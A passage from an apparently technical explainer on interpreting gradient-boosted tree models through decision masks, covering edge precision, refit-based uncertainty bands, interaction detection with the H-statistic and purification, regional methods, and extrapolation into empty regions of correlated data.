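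Some relationships have a known shape but no single direction. *ParamBoost* (2026) can require a feature's curve to be convex, or bending upwards throughout. Such a curve crosses a cutoff at most twice, so a mask could show danger at both extremes but no stray stripes of danger between them. The method builds its curves from polynomial pieces, and a curvature constraint requires the curves to be continuous, without the jumps of an ordinary tree.

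### How finely a model can place an edge

Binning limits how precisely even a correctly trained model can place an edge. With 10,000 training cases and 255 bins, each bin holds about 39 cases.

The minimum leaf size also limits where thresholds can fall. Scikit-learn's histogram booster requires at least 20 training cases in each leaf by default, so with 100 training cases, every split threshold must lie between the 20th and 81st values of the feature. If the true risk changes only for the 10 cases with the highest values, no edge can appear where the risk changes.

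By default, XGBoost requires the second derivatives in a leaf to sum to at least 1. Each case contributes $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its predicted probability, so a leaf needs only four cases at $p = 0.5$ but about 51 at $p = 0.02$. This alone makes edges coarser in low-risk regions.

Split thresholds also depend on which cases are in the training data. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques*, a Wells Fargo overview (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), notes that a small change in the data can produce a very different tree, especially if the tree is deep or the features are highly correlated. An ensemble reduces some of this instability, but where the score changes gradually with a feature, a small change in the score can still move the mask's edge a long way.

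### Refitting the model

The direct way to measure this uncertainty is to retrain the model on resampled data and see how much the result changes. A band around a partial dependence curve often omits this uncertainty. It may show only the sampling error from the background data for one fixed model, and that error shrinks towards zero as the background data grow, even if the model is unstable.

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, developed a band that includes refitting. Their procedure trains $m$ models on different resamples and computes each model's partial dependence on the cases left out of its resample. The variance of the average curve at each point is then

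$$\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) s^2$$

where $s^2$ is the variance between the $m$ curves, and $n_{\text{test}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ are the numbers of cases left out and used for training. The second term in the brackets is a correction. The resamples share many cases, so the curves resemble each other more than curves from truly new datasets would. With 15 refits, each trained on 63.2% of the data, the correction makes the band about three times as wide.

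The wider band is necessary because, in simulations with linear models, single trees and random forests, uncorrected 95% bands contained the correct value only 33% to 59% of the time, compared with 80% to 98% for corrected bands. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits, because with many more the band becomes too narrow again. They also prefer bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement, as the more cautious choice. On data about 1,599 wines, the band that included refitting was visibly wider than the fixed-model band, and the models differed most for wines with very low or very high alcohol content.

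A band on the score axis still has to be converted into a range on the feature axis. In the lender's gradual model, the score rises by 0.1 per thousand dollars, so an uncertainty of 0.3 in the score leaves the edge uncertain by about 3,000 dollars in either direction. In the model with a single large step, the same uncertainty in the score doesn't move the edge, though the step's location may vary between refits. It is therefore simpler to draw the mask for every refit and colour each point by the share of refits that give a positive decision. This also handles refits in which an edge disappears or a second one appears.

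Missing data add further uncertainty if the analyst fills in the gaps before training. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Golchian and Wright, 2025) tested this with small XGBoost models on simulated data with up to 40% of values missing. Filling each gap once made the confidence bands too narrow. Filling the gaps many times with different plausible values, and refitting the model each time, brought coverage for partial dependence close to or above the level for complete data.

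The choice of model matters as well. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages the partial dependence curves of all the models that perform nearly as well as the best one, and resamples from this set to get a band. The band reflects how much the curves differ between good models, which refitting a single model would miss.

None of these bands accounts for errors that all the models share. If the training procedure tends to flatten a steep rise, every refit flattens it, and the edges may agree closely while all being wrong. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) says such a band can be read as a range for the true relationship only if the learning algorithm is unbiased, which it calls a strong and untestable assumption. The assumption is doubtful for boosted trees, because their leaf limits and penalties deliberately restrict how closely the model fits the data.

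### Cut points from boosted trees in medicine

Researchers sometimes turn an edge into a clinical cut point. Redlich, Pfaehler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Survival Prediction in Pediatric Adrenocortical Tumors*, using data on 97 German children with a rare adrenal tumour. They trained an XGBoost survival model on 77 children, 23 of whom had died, and kept the other 20 for testing. The model used tumour volume, tumour stage, the presence of distant metastases, and whether surgery had removed the whole tumour.

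They looked for the volume above which the SHAP values for volume became mostly positive, meaning that volume pushed the predicted risk above average. In a single fit, this cut point was 133.9 mL, with a 95% interval from 119.7 to 138.8 mL. When they refitted the model on 500 bootstrap samples, the median cut point rose to about 190 mL and the interval widened to 127 to 910 mL.

The first interval doesn't contain the second estimate, so anyone who stopped after one fit would have been far too confident. Redlich and colleagues point out that 190 mL is close to the conventional cut point of 200 mL, but the interval around 190 mL also includes volumes more than four times as large, so the agreement only weakly supports either number. The cut point marks above-average risk among these children, and could move in a group with a different mix of tumours. Dividing the patients into two groups by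 the single-fit cut point of 133.9 mL alone ranked 79% of comparable pairs in the test set correctly, but that set contained only six deaths. The study had no external validation, which its authors call essential.

A cut point in a paper that uses boosted trees may not come from the trees. *Development of a prognostic nomogram for ocular melanoma* trains an XGBoost model and also divides patients at an age of 61 years, a tumour diameter of 14.9 mm and a thickness of 5.1 mm. Those three values came from separate software, X-tile, which looks for the division that best separates the survival curves. A mask of the XGBoost model need not have edges at those values.

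Validating a cut point properly means fixing it before looking at the new patients' outcomes. *Development and External Validation of Machine Learning Models for Ionized Calcium Estimation* did this with two alternative cutoffs for a model's predicted calcium level, 1.0872 and 1.0853 mmol/L. It chose them using only predictions for development patients whom the model hadn't seen in training, then applied both unchanged to an external cohort. The same procedure would work for a tumour volume of 190 mL, given enough new patients, but the disease is very rare.

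## What a mask shows about interactions

Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. The colours in a two-feature mask show only which side of the cutoff the score is on. A patch of colour in one corner can therefore suggest a rule such as "high income and low debt" even when the two features don't interact in the score. A mask can also hide an interaction that is present in the score.

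### Corners without interactions

Suppose one model's score starts at −1.5, and each of two features adds 1 when it is high. A second model's score is 1 when neither feature is high, 2 when only one is, and 5 when both are.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | −1.5 (negative) | 1 (positive) |
| Only one high | −0.5 (negative) | 2 (positive) |
| Both high | 0.5 (positive) | 5 (positive) |

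The first model has no interaction, because each feature adds exactly 1 when it is high, whatever the value of the other. Its mask still looks like an "and" rule, since it is positive only in the corner where both features are high. With a starting value of −0.5, the same model would be positive whenever at least one feature is high, and its mask would look like an "or" rule.

The second model contains an interaction, because raising one feature adds 1 to the score when the other is low and 3 when the other is high. Its mask has a single colour because every score is above the cutoff of 0. At a cutoff of 3, the mask would show the same "and" pattern as the first model's.

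Whether features interact also depends on the scale. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) discuss the product $x_1x_2$, which contains an interaction, and its logarithm, $\ln x_1 + \ln x_2$, which doesn't, in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. A mask can't distinguish the two, since the product is above 0.25 exactly where the sum of the logarithms is above ln 0.25. As with ICE curves, features that don't interact in the score can still interact in the probability.

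### When the colours do prove an interaction

One pattern does settle the matter. Pick two values of each plotted feature, so that the four combinations form the corners of a rectangle. If the score is a sum of one function of each feature, then

$$F(a,c) + F(b,d) = F(a,d) + F(b,c)$$

If two opposite corners of the rectangle are positive and the other two are negative, as on a checkerboard, one side of the equation is above 0 and the other is not, so the score can't be additive. No increasing transformation of the score would remove the interaction, because the mask would stay the same. If a two-colour mask contains no such rectangle, some additive score could have produced it, so we can't tell from the colours alone whether there is an interaction.

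The three-tree model illustrates both cases. Here are its masks over $x_1$ and $x_3$ at the two levels of $x_2$, with the scores written in:

| | $x_1$ up to 4 | 4 to 6 | above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$x_2$ low:** $x_3$ high | −2.5 (negative) | −0.5 (negative) | 1.5 (positive) |
| **$x_2$ low:** $x_3$ low | −0.5 (negative) | 1.5 (positive) | −0.5 (negative) |
| **$x_2$ high:** $x_3$ high | −1.5 (negative) | 0.5 (positive) | 2.5 (positive) |
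| **$x_2$ high:** $x_3$ low | 0.5 (positive) | 2.5 (positive) | 0.5 (positive) |

When $x_2$ is low, the four cells on either side of $x_1 = 6$ form a checkerboard, which proves that $x_1$ and $x_3$ interact. The edge at $x_1 = 4$ does not prove an interaction, even though it appears only when $x_3$ is low. Crossing 4 raises the score by 2 in both rows, but in the upper row the score starts too low for this increase to bring it to 0.

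When $x_2$ is high, the mask has no checkerboard and no edge at 6. The score still contains the same interaction, but an analyst with only this mask could reasonably suppose that the score is additive. Raising $x_2$ adds 1 to the score everywhere, so $x_2$ does not interact with the other features, although the two masks look so different that it seems to.

The checkerboard test works for slice masks and for averaged masks based on the mean score, but not for masks based on a majority vote. Suppose a third of the background rows are positive only when both plotted features are low, another third only when both are high, and the remaining third always. The vote is then positive when the features are both low or both high, since two thirds of the rows are positive, and negative otherwise, since only one third are. The resulting mask is a checkerboard, even though the scores for each group could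 be additive in the two features.

It is much better to look for interactions in the score itself. The plot should colour the plane by score and overlay the mask's edges as lines, which still show where an interaction affects decisions. If the score is additive, any two rows of the plot differ by the same amount in every column. In the three-tree model, raising $x_3$ changes the score by −2, −2 and +2 in the three columns at both levels of $x_2$, so the interaction is equally visible in both plots.

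### Main effects and interactions

A functional decomposition puts numbers on this comparison. It writes the score as a constant, a main effect for each feature, an interaction for each pair, and further terms for larger groups:

$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \dots$$

Partial dependence provides one way to calculate the terms. The constant $f_0$ is the average score, and a main effect is the feature's partial dependence minus that constant. The interaction is what remains of the joint partial dependence:

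$$f_{jk} = \bar F_{jk} - \bar F_j - \bar F_k + f_0$$

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the average score is 5. Fixing the first feature at some value gives a partial dependence of 10, fixing the second gives 3, and fixing both gives 12. The main effects are therefore 5 and −2. Without an interaction, fixing both features would give 5 + 5 − 2 = 8, so the interaction is 4.

SHAP values combine these parts by giving each of the two features its main effect plus half of the interaction. If the model has only these two features, the first gets 5 + 2 = 7 and the second gets −2 + 2 = 0. The second feature then appears to have no effect on the prediction, although it has a negative main effect and a large interaction with the first.

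*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) extends SHAP to report interactions separately for tree ensembles. For one district in the California house price data, latitude appears to raise the predicted price when measured by ordinary SHAP values. The extended version assigns most of that contribution to latitude and longitude jointly, so the exact location matters more than latitude alone. However, the algorithm builds on the weighted traversal, so its results can depend on the order of the splits.

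### The division depends on a convention

The second model's scores of 1, 2, 2 and 5 have at least three correct descriptions:

- Start at 1, add 1 for each high feature, and add another 2 if both are high.
- Start at 5, subtract 3 for each low feature, and add 2 back if both are low.
- Start at 2.5, add 1 for each high feature and subtract 1 for each low one. Then add 0.5 if the two features match, and subtract 0.5 if they don't.

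The "main effect" of going from low to high is 1, 3 or 2 points, depending on the description. All three descriptions give identical predictions, so the model provides no basis for choosing between them. Lengerich and colleagues recommend the functional ANOVA, a convention that attributes as much as possible to main effects. It requires each interaction to average zero along every row and column of its table, weighted by how common the cases are. When the four combinations are equally common, this gives the third description.

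They also provide an algorithm, purification, that converts any tree ensemble to this form. It subtracts each row's mean from that row of the interaction table and adds it to one feature's main effect, then does the same with the columns for the other feature, and repeats until all the means are zero. In the first description, the interaction table contains 0, 0, 0 and 2. Subtracting the row means leaves 0 and 0 in one row and −1 and 1 in the other. Subtracting the column means then leaves 0.5 in the matching cells and −0.5 in the non-matching cells, as in the third description. In simulations, nearly all of the transfer happened in the first pass.

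The result depends on the data as well as the model. If the second feature were high in 80% of cases, independently of the first, the first feature's main effect would be 2.6 points instead of 2. When features are correlated, the functional ANOVA and the formula based on partial dependence can give different results.

Lengerich and colleagues trained XGBoost with depth-2 trees to imitate COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Many of the main effects read directly from the trees had the opposite sign to those in models designed to learn main effects first. After purification, the main effects agreed much better with those models. In a similar model of California house prices, the unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude implied that the most expensive property was in the Pacific Ocean.

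Masks avoid this problem because they use the total score, which is the same under every convention. Applying the cutoff to an interaction term alone makes no sense, because the model doesn't base any decision on that term alone.

### The H-statistic

With 42 features, there are 861 pairs to check, so an analyst needs a way to decide which ones to plot. The best-known measure is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, based on partial dependence:

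$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[\bar F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - \bar F_j(x_{ij}) - \bar F_k(x_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_i \bar F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}$$

Each function has its mean subtracted, and the sums run over the rows of the data. $H^2$ is the fraction of the pair's joint variation that the two separate curves don't explain. For scores of 1, 2, 2 and 5 in equally common cells, the numerator is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the denominator is 9, so $H^2$ is 0.11 and $H$ is 0.33. In the three-tree model, $H$ is exactly 0 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, however different the masks look. For $x_1$ and $x_3$, it is 0.69 if all the cells are equally common.

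Counting how often two features appear in the same tree does not reliably measure their interaction, because the contributions of different trees can cancel. Friedman and Popescu suggest first using a version of $H$ that measures whether a feature interacts with any other, and then checking pairs only for the features that do.

Because the denominator of $H^2$ includes the main effects, $H^2$ can change even when the interaction does not. If the main effects in the example were ±3 instead of ±1, the interaction would be the same size, but $H^2$ would fall from 0.11 to 0.014. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) reports a simulation with small main effects in which $H$ was close to 1 for two interactions, although one was twice as strong as the other.

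For irrelevant features, the denominator of $H$ is close to zero, so noise can produce a high value. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell et al., 2018) fits a boosted model to simulated data with an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the two highest values of $H$ belong to pairs of features that have no effect on the outcome. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (Inglis et al., 2021) finds that most such false positives disappear without the division. The undivided version is also more useful for masks, because its square root is in score units and can be compared with the distance to the cutoff.

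Correlated features are harder to deal with. In another simulation by Inglis and colleagues, the undivided version still showed a moderate interaction between two correlated features that didn't interact in the true function. Sometimes the model really does contain the false interaction. Friedman and Popescu explain that a model can approximate a curved effect of one feature by combining that feature with a correlated one, with little loss of accuracy. They suggest favouring repeated splits on the same feature during training, as far as this doesn't reduce accuracy.

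There is no agreed value of $H$ above which an interaction counts as strong. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) adds that $H$ can exceed 1 and is unstable when calculated on a sample of rows. Friedman and Popescu use a test similar to Goldstein and colleagues' check on crossing curves. They generate artificial labels from a model of single-split trees, which can't contain interactions, then retrain the full model on those labels, recalculate $H$, and repeat. An interaction is credible if $H$ from the real labels is higher than nearly all the values from the artificial labels.

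*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that shuffles the labels instead and measures how much the shapes of the ICE curves vary. It's simpler, but shuffling also destroys the main effects, so Friedman and Popescu's test is probably the better guide to whether a model needs interactions in addition to its main effects. Both tests require many refits, so it is sensible to reserve them for the few pairs that matter and to look at those pairs' score surfaces too.

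### Models with complete pictures

Another option is to train a model that contains no interactions beyond pairs. A boosted model with trees of depth 2 is one example. Each leaf lies behind at most two tests, so its output depends on at most two features. SelfExplainML's *XGBoost Depth 2*, a page of documentation for the Python toolbox PiML, explains how to rewrite such a model exactly:

1. Assign each leaf that depends on one feature to that feature's main effect, and each leaf that depends on two features to their pair.
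2. Collect the split thresholds for each feature or pair, and add up the leaf values in every interval or rectangle.
3. Purify the tables, so that the main effects and interactions are unique.

The result is a set of curves and two-feature tables whose sum is the model's score. The three-tree model already has this form, with one curve for $x_1$, one for $x_2$, and a table for $x_1$ and $x_3$.

Explainable boosting machines, developed by InterpretML's maintainers, have the same structure but are trained in two stages. The first stage fits the main effects by boosting small trees that each use one feature. The second selects a limited number of feature pairs and fits their tables to the remaining errors. The main effects therefore need less purification than those of an ordinary depth-2 model, although Lengerich and colleagues found that purification still changed some of them noticeably.

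These pictures describe the score completely, but none of them is a decision mask. Finding the decision for a case means reading its value from every curve and table, adding the values, and comparing the total with the cutoff. Masks are easiest to interpret when the model has no interactions. The unplotted features then affect a slice only through the sum of their contributions, so all slices over the same two features share one score surface and differ only in the cutoff. If the other features contribute −0.8, the mask is positive where the two plotted features and the constant add up to more than 0.8. A single contour plot can therefore replace all the slices. If the model includes pairwise interactions, this works only when neither plotted feature interacts with an unplotted one.

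How much accuracy this loses depends on the data. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares several such models with XGBoost on 24 public datasets. XGBoost beat the version without pairs, which uses only main effects, on 12 of 14 regression datasets but only 5 of 10 classification datasets.

The same benchmark includes CALM, a new type of model that gives each feature several curves and chooses between them using the values of other features. Where XGBoost beat the version without pairs, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. Explainable boosting machines with pairs did better than CALM on 11 of the 24 datasets and worse on one, which suggests that pairs often close at least a third of the gap. These machines used about 15 pairs on average, far fewer than the number possible in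 most large datasets.

Limiting a model to single features and pairs can reduce its accuracy much more if the outcome depends on three features jointly. In one of the paper's simulations, two features determined which of four curves described the effect of a third. An explainable boosting machine with pairs explained 71% of the variance, compared with 48% without pairs and 99% for CALM.

A complete set of plots can also be hard to read. In a user study, 25 participants used CALM's curves or a pair model's curve and heatmaps to answer questions about how the hour of day affects predicted bicycle rentals. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The 13 participants who considered themselves advanced or expert did no better with the heatmaps, scoring 31%. The study was small and didn't vary the order of the two conditions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the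 result is still a good reason to show a few labelled curves alongside any two-feature plot.

### Dividing the data into regions

Regional methods explain an already trained model by finding groups of cases within which a feature has nearly the same effect on every case. VINE clustered ICE curves and then searched for a rule to describe each cluster. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio found that these clusters sometimes mixed curves with visibly different shapes. REPID combines the clustering and the rule search by growing a decision tree whose splits make the curves within each group more alike.

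REPID first subtracts each curve's mean, so that only its shape matters. It then tries every split on the other features and chooses the one that minimizes the total squared distance between the curves and their group's average. In the three-tree model, splitting the $x_1$ curves at $x_3 = 5$ reduces this distance to zero, while splitting them on $x_2$ does not reduce it.

Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on a random forest trained on 500 simulated cases with six features. The outcome changed by −8, 0, 8 or 16 for each unit increase in $x_2$, depending on $x_1$ and $x_3$, and $x_3$ had the larger influence. REPID split on $x_3$ first, which removed 83.5% of the variation in the shapes of the curves. It then split both groups on $x_1$, which removed another 14%, and used none of the other three features.

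Results on real data are less tidy. In a random forest that predicts survival on the *Titanic*, the effect of age depended mainly on sex, passenger class and fare, and the regions removed 64% of the variation. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival fell steeply from birth to age 20–30. For women who paid high fares, it was high at every age. These curves show probabilities, so some of the variation may come only from their different starting levels.

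REPID finds separate regions for each feature, which becomes confusing when several features are of interest. Its successor GADGET looks for one set of regions that works for all of them. In a simulation by Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, the slope of $x_1$ was 3 when $x_3$ was positive and −3 otherwise, so the ordinary partial dependence curve for $x_1$ was nearly flat. GADGET made one split, at $x_3 = -0.003$, which removed 99% of the variation across all three features.

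In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) generalise these methods and report results for a boosted model of hourly bicycle rentals. On data not used to choose the regions, they measured how far the individual ICE curves were from the partial dependence. A region tree of depth 1 left 30% of the original disagreement, depth 2 left 12%, and depth 3 left 4%, so at most eight regions were enough for the average curves to represent nearly all the cases. The method works best when effects change abruptly; gradual changes may need too many regions to be useful.

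GRANITE can also keep pairwise interactions and remove only those that involve more features, which suits two-feature masks well. In the bicycle data, it split only on whether the day was a working day, and kept the interaction between hour and temperature within each group. Two averaged plots over hour and temperature, one for working days and one for days off, then show differences between the groups that a single plot would average out.

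As with VINE's clusters, cases in the same region can still get different decisions, so each region's mask should show the share of cases that get each decision, instead of two colours. The regions can also change when the model changes. CALM uses the same kind of region trees, and when its developers refitted it on five overlapping parts of each dataset, all five versions had the same tree structure for 71% of features. That figure includes features that never needed a split, so the regions for features with real interactions may be less stable.

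## Colours where there are no data

Slice masks and averaged masks both extrapolate, because they run the model on combinations of feature values that no training case has. The model returns a score for any combination, so the plot colours empty regions the same way as crowded ones. When features are strongly correlated, empty regions can cover most of the plane.

### Three models that agree on all the data

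Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, run from 0 to 10 and are equal in every case. Half the cases lie on each side of 5, and the class is positive above 5. Model A uses only $x_1$, with a score of −2 up to 5 and 2 above it. Model B does the same with $x_2$. Model C uses both equally, so each feature contributes −1 or 1.

| | Both low | Both high | Only $x_1$ high | Only $x_2$ high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
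| Share of the data | 50% | 50% | none | none |
| Model A | −2 (negative) | 2 (positive) | 2 (positive) | −2 (negative) |
| Model B | −2 (negative) | 2 (positive) | −2 (negative) | 2 (positive) |
| Model C | −2 (negative) | 2 (positive) | 0 (negative) | 0 (negative) |

All three models classify every case correctly, including any new case with $x_2 = x_1$, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. Their masks differ only in the two empty quadrants. Model A's mask has a vertical edge at $x_1 = 5$, and model B's has a horizontal edge at $x_2 = 5$. Model C's mask looks like an "and" rule only because a score of exactly 0 counts as negative. Adding 0.01 to its score would make both empty quadrants positive, so the mask would look like an "or" rule, but no decision on the data would change.

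A slice along $x_1$ with $x_2$ fixed at 3 has an edge at 5 in model A and none in model B. The only real cases on this slice have $x_1 = 3$, so the rest of the slice is extrapolation. Averaging doesn't avoid the extrapolation, because half of the altered rows fall in an empty quadrant at every value of $x_1$. The averaged mask along $x_1$ has an edge at 5 for models A and C but none for model B, whose mean score is 0 at every value of $x_1$.

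The two features offer splits with exactly the same gain, so the model that training produces is a matter of chance. It depends on how the software breaks ties, or on which features each tree may use if the trees are given random subsets. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes the same point about groups of correlated features with identical distributions, any of which a model can use first. It concludes that no importance ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Masks have the same problem, since retraining with a new random seed could move an edge from one axis to the other.

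### Constant beyond the last threshold

A tree "cannot extrapolate a trend" (*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026*, 2026). Outside the training range it returns the value of the nearest leaf, so its predictions give no sign that it is extrapolating, whereas a linear model's score keeps growing and eventually looks absurd. In the lender's model, an applicant with a debt of 12,000 dollars has the same predicted repayment probability, 0.57, at an income of 51,000 dollars and at an income of 51 million.

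*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) counts this as an advantage, because predictions stay within the range of observed values when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. That is a fair argument for using trees, but the predictions can still be wrong. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) trained models on buildings with at most 25% glazing and tested them on buildings with 40%. Heating load rises with glazing, but the trees' predictions stayed flat, as did their uncertainty intervals, which come from the same leaves. For three of the tree-based methods, including a quantile version of LightGBM, the intervals contained the true value for only 2% of the buildings.

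Classifiers are not always confident in regions without data. Results with boosted trees in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) suggest that cases unlike the training data often land in leaves with mixed classes, which would give them moderate probabilities. But a probability near 0.5 can also mean that the classes overlap in that region, so colouring the plane by probability doesn't show where the data end.

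A minimum leaf size doesn't prevent empty cells either. *On the reduction of negative-weight events in MC@NLO with Machine Learning techniques* points out that a minimum number of cases per leaf does not guarantee that minimum in the smaller regions where leaves of different trees overlap. In model C, every leaf contains half of the data, yet two of the four cells contain none. Large masks consist mostly of empty cells. With 10,000 training cases, at least 84% of the cells in a 65,025-cell mask are empty. Many of these lie between real cases and are harmless, but those far from any case are a concern.

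### How forests fill an empty corner

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied these regions using simulated data, for which the right answer is known. In one simulation, the outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ had no effect. Both features were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.9, so the 200 training points lay near the diagonal. They trained a random forest on each of 100 such datasets and averaged the predictions.

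The true contours are vertical lines, since only $x_1$ matters. The forests' contours were roughly vertical among the training points but turned diagonal in the two empty corners. The edge of a mask made from these predictions with a cutoff of 0.5 would therefore bend away from vertical outside the data, as if $x_2$ mattered.

The shape of the leaves explains the bend. A leaf that covers the corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low must also contain some training cases. In some trees it extends to cases where both features are low, and in others to cases where both are high. The forest averages the two kinds of tree, so its prediction in the corner is too low. The ICE curves were reasonably accurate where there were data, but they were much less accurate elsewhere, which made $x_2$ look more important than it is. Neural networks went wrong in a different way, with predictions in the empty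 corners that varied widely between networks.

A larger simulation, repeated 50 times, had ten features and 2,000 cases. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features, and the first five had a weight of 1. Hooker and Mentch measured permutation importance, which is the rise in a model's error after shuffling one feature's column. Shuffling creates the same kind of artificial rows as partial dependence. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for forests, neural networks and linear regression. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked these two above the other three features with a weight of 1 for forests and networks, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking for linear regression was still correct.

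Correlation therefore causes errors only when the model is flexible. If the true relationship is linear, a linear model's partial dependence has the right slope however correlated the features are, because the straight line continues correctly into the empty corners. In a variant where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had smaller weights, more data reduced the error at high correlations, but some remained even with 5,000 cases. These simulations used regression and random forests, but boosted classifiers fill empty corners with the same kind of boxes.

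### True to the model or true to the data

People disagree about whether evaluating a model on impossible cases is a mistake. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this dispute for two versions of SHAP values. One version sets some features to chosen values and leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, as partial dependence does, which critics object to because it uses impossible data points. The other gives the remaining features values that they tend to take alongside the chosen ones. Critics of this version object that it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use.

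Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and give an example for each side. When a bank has refused a loan, they argue, the explanation should describe the bank's own model. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by both versions, and set the top features one by one to their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the first version's ranking. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because in a linear model the first version ranks features by exactly how much setting them to their averages would change the score.

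Their second example, a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug, used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The second version found more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking. When several genes are correlated, a sparse model tends to pick one of them almost arbitrarily, but a researcher deciding which genes to test next would want to know about the others too.

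The three models above show why both sides are partly right. Suppose a typing error produces a case with $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 3$. Model A classes it as positive and model B as negative, as their masks correctly predict. Anyone who tests a fixed model for errors or manipulation needs to know what it does in the empty quadrants. Molnar and colleagues, in their paper on pitfalls, also accept extrapolation as the correct choice for studying a model's sensitivity outside the data.

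However, Model A's mask is not evidence that $x_1$ rather than $x_2$ determines the class in the real world. The answer is not identified, in the statistical sense, because the data fit every possibility equally well, and more data of the same kind would not change this. Only cases in which the two features differ, or outside knowledge of how they work, could settle it. A report can safely say that "the model's decision changes at $x_1 = 5$ when $x_2$ is 3", but the claim that "risk rises once $x_1$ exceeds 5" needs support from real cases near that boundary.

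### Showing where the data are

The simplest remedy is to draw the training cases on the mask. In a slice mask, though, many of them may be far from the slice on the fixed features, so the condvis2 package shows only nearby cases. Hurley and colleagues measure each case's distance $d_i$ from the reference point on the fixed features and convert it into a similarity:

$$s_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

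The user chooses $\sigma$, the distance at which cases disappear. On a curve, the points fade as their similarity falls. Faded points would be hard to see on a coloured plane, so there the package shrinks them instead. In the slice with $x_2$ fixed at 3 and $\sigma = 1$, the visible cases have $x_2$ between 2 and 4, and therefore also $x_1$ between 2 and 4. The reader can see at once that Model A's edge at 5 has no cases near it.

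O'Connell and colleagues give an example from real data on lung function in children. Their support vector machine uses age, height, sex and whether the child smokes to predict how much air a child can breathe out in one second. For 14-year-olds, smoking is associated with slightly worse lung function, but in a slice for six-year-old girls, smoking appears to improve it. The overlay shows no smokers near that slice because the data contain no six-year-old smokers.

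Comparing two different models is another good check. O'Connell and colleagues fitted a support vector machine and an additive model to data from a power plant. In the slice they show, the two curves look quite different except near the data. Such disagreement suggests that the data don't determine the answer. However, two models can agree in an empty region by accident, especially if both are tree ensembles.

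With many features, nearly every slice is far from nearly every case. In Hurley and colleagues' comparison of reference points, medoid slices had 22 to 25 nearby cases on average, but the similarities of those cases added up to only 3.7 in the decathlon data and 7.6 in the Ames house sales. Most of the visible cases were therefore barely similar enough to be shown. A larger $\sigma$ would have shown more cases, but the added ones would have been less relevant to the slice.

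### Fading and blanking cells

An alternative is to fade or blank the mask wherever the data are too far away. This requires measuring each grid point's distance from the data across all features, including the fixed ones. Euclidean distance works badly when features are correlated. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre, but (2, 2) is unremarkable while (2, −2) is almost impossible.

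The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the training data and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. The distance is 2.1 for the first point and 8.9 for the second. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) uses this distance to measure how far held-out observations lie outside the training data, and reports the share beyond the 95th percentile of the training observations' distances. The same percentile is a reasonable default limit for a mask.

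The Mahalanobis distance treats the data as a single oval cloud, so it misses gaps between clusters. It also fails when one feature is an exact copy of another, because $\Sigma$ then has no inverse. The distance to the nearest few training cases avoids both problems. With such a rule, most of the two empty quadrants in the three-model example would be blank, and the three masks would look almost the same.

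Any distance measure also counts features that the model hardly uses, so a grid point may seem remote only because of an unusual value that has no effect on the score. Leaving unimportant features out of the distance helps. Blanking a region also hides the model's decisions there, which someone testing a fixed model wants to see. Hatching over the colours is better for most purposes because it marks the extrapolated region and keeps those decisions visible.

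It also helps to check which pairs of features have large empty regions before drawing their masks. For a related purpose, O'Connell and colleagues divide the area of the convex hull of the data (the smallest convex shape that contains all the points) by the area of the rectangle that encloses it. A ratio near 1 means the corners are mostly occupied, while the ratio is 0 when all the points lie on the line $x_2 = x_1$. Computing the ratio for all 861 pairs of 42 features takes little time, but a single outlier can enlarge the hull and hide a gap.

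### Conditional averages

An averaged mask can avoid most extrapolation by averaging only over rows that really have the plotted value, or one close to it:

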